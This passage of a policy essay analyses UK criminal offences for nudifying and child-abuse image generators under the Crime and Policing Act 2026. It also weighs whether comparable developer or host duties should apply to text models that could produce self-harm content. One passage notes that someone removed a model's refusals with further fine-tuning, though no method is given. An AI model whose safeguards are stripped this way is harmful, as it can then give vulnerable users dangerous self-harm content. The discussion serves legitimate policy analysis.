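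That defence is hard to apply to an open model. A company running a service can require proof of consent and close accounts, but a developer loses those options once people download the weights. Before release, the developer can remove nude images from the training data or forbid misuse in the licence, and a court would have to decide whether that was everything the developer could reasonably do.

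The offence also applies differently to hosts and makers. A site that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know the file was such a generator when the user provided it, and promptly removes it or disables access on finding out. The site therefore does not have to inspect every model in advance, but it risks prosecution if it receives a notice identifying a nudifying model and does nothing.

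A related offence covers generators of child sexual abuse images and carries a maximum sentence of five years. It makes possessing such a model a crime unless a defence applies, for example that the person neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. In late August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked this offence as not in force. Once it is in force, such a model may itself count as illegal content on a model-sharing site, because possessing it will be a crime.

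Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) explains that the older law banned making, possessing and distributing the abuse images but did not cover models fine-tuned to produce them. The article also lists possession among the offences for intimate image generators, but section 99 does not include it. The government had resisted a separate proposal to criminalise possession of nudifying tools. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, said the proposal would have caught legitimate tools, such as those doctors use, and missed the people who supply harmful ones (Parallel Parliament, *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026).

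### Why text is different

The final Act has no equivalent offence for a model that may write self-harm content. Parliament came closest with the Lords' chatbot offence, which would have applied to anyone who could "create, supply, or otherwise make available" a chatbot producing the listed content. That would probably have covered a developer publishing a model trained to converse. It might not have covered a raw model that only continues text and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, because the proposed definition required a chatbot to be designed to mimic a human or human conversation.

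The government preferred regulation to criminal law, but the difference between images and text also helps explain the result. A nudifying model has an obvious harmful purpose and few lawful uses, whereas the ability to write self-harm content is much harder to separate from ordinary abilities. A model that can write a tender scene between two lovers can also write one in which a lover approves of a suicide, and a model that can explain medicines to nurses can also give dangerous doses.

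A tool is also much easier to ban if its output is always illegal. Making a sexual image of a child is a crime whoever sees it, whereas writing about suicide is usually lawful and becomes criminal only when someone intends to encourage or assist suicide.

Existing offences may still cover the worst case. Somebody who fine-tunes a model to push vulnerable people towards suicide, and gives it to them for that purpose, has done something capable of encouraging suicide and has done it with that intent. Parliament could also create a narrow offence of supplying a model "adapted" for this, copying the test for image generators. This would be reasonable but would probably catch few people, because most dangerous replies are likely to come from general models whose makers and operators did not intend them.

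### The dispute over duties before release

Baroness Kidron has made the main British case for duties on those who build models. The November 2025 version of her proposal for risk assessments on child sexual abuse images would have required providers outside the Online Safety Act to agree safety measures with the National Crime Agency or face a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue.

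She cited the open-source image model Stable Diffusion. The BBC reported in June 2023 that people were using it to generate child sexual abuse material, and researchers at Stanford University later found such material in the datasets used to train it. This is strong evidence for a duty on developers, because only the developer, not an app, host or cloud company, could have cleaned the data before training. But Kidron's wording applied to providers of online services, so it might not have covered a developer that only posted its weights on someone else's site.

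The evidence is weaker for self-harm. Developers can test how a model responds to a suicidal user and train it to answer better, and any start-up that uses the published version benefits. But the stranger in the earlier example removed the refusals with some further training. Leaving material out of the training data is harder to undo, but leaving out everything a model would need to encourage self-harm would also damage its ability to discuss illness or grief.

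Opponents of developers' duties can also point out that the developer of an open model cannot see how people use it after release. Prosecutors in Florida have issued criminal subpoenas to OpenAI over a gunman's use of its platform, according to RPC. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and can trace how he used it. If he had run an open model at home, its developer would have had no conversations to hand over and no account to suspend. Clement-Jones mentioned that American families are suing over chatbots as defective products. The developer of an open model could reply to such a claim that somebody else had altered the product that did the harm.

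It is also hard to say who in the chain should be responsible. Lord Davies, speaking for the Conservatives, asked whether the Lords' chatbot offence would punish the engineer, the employee who published the chatbot, the managers, the investors or the chief executive, and whether Apple would be liable for listing the app (Parallel Parliament). These are fair questions about a crime that carries a prison sentence, but they are less of a problem for a regulatory duty, which can fall on the company that releases the model.

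Research needs protection too. The image-generator offences have defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the security services, and for Ofcom and those assisting it, but no general defence for academics. If Parliament copied these offences and their defences for self-harm, a university team could need legal advice before fine-tuning a model to imitate a harmful companion and test safeguards against it.

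Rei-Anderson, writing for CREATe, doubts that hosts could assess every model they store, and the case against requiring them to try seems strong. The image offences use a more workable rule, which requires a host to act once it knows what a file is. A similar rule for self-harm could cover models plainly adapted to encourage it and exclude general-purpose models.

The most defensible duty for developers would be to test a model before release, publish the results on self-harm, and say how easily users can remove the safeguards. This would cost a large company little and give start-ups information they need for their own risk assessments. The duty should not make the developer responsible for every later version of the model. Even so, it would not cover a hobbyist who releases a fine-tuned model anonymously, and a regulator would have trouble enforcing it against a developer with no business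 in the country.
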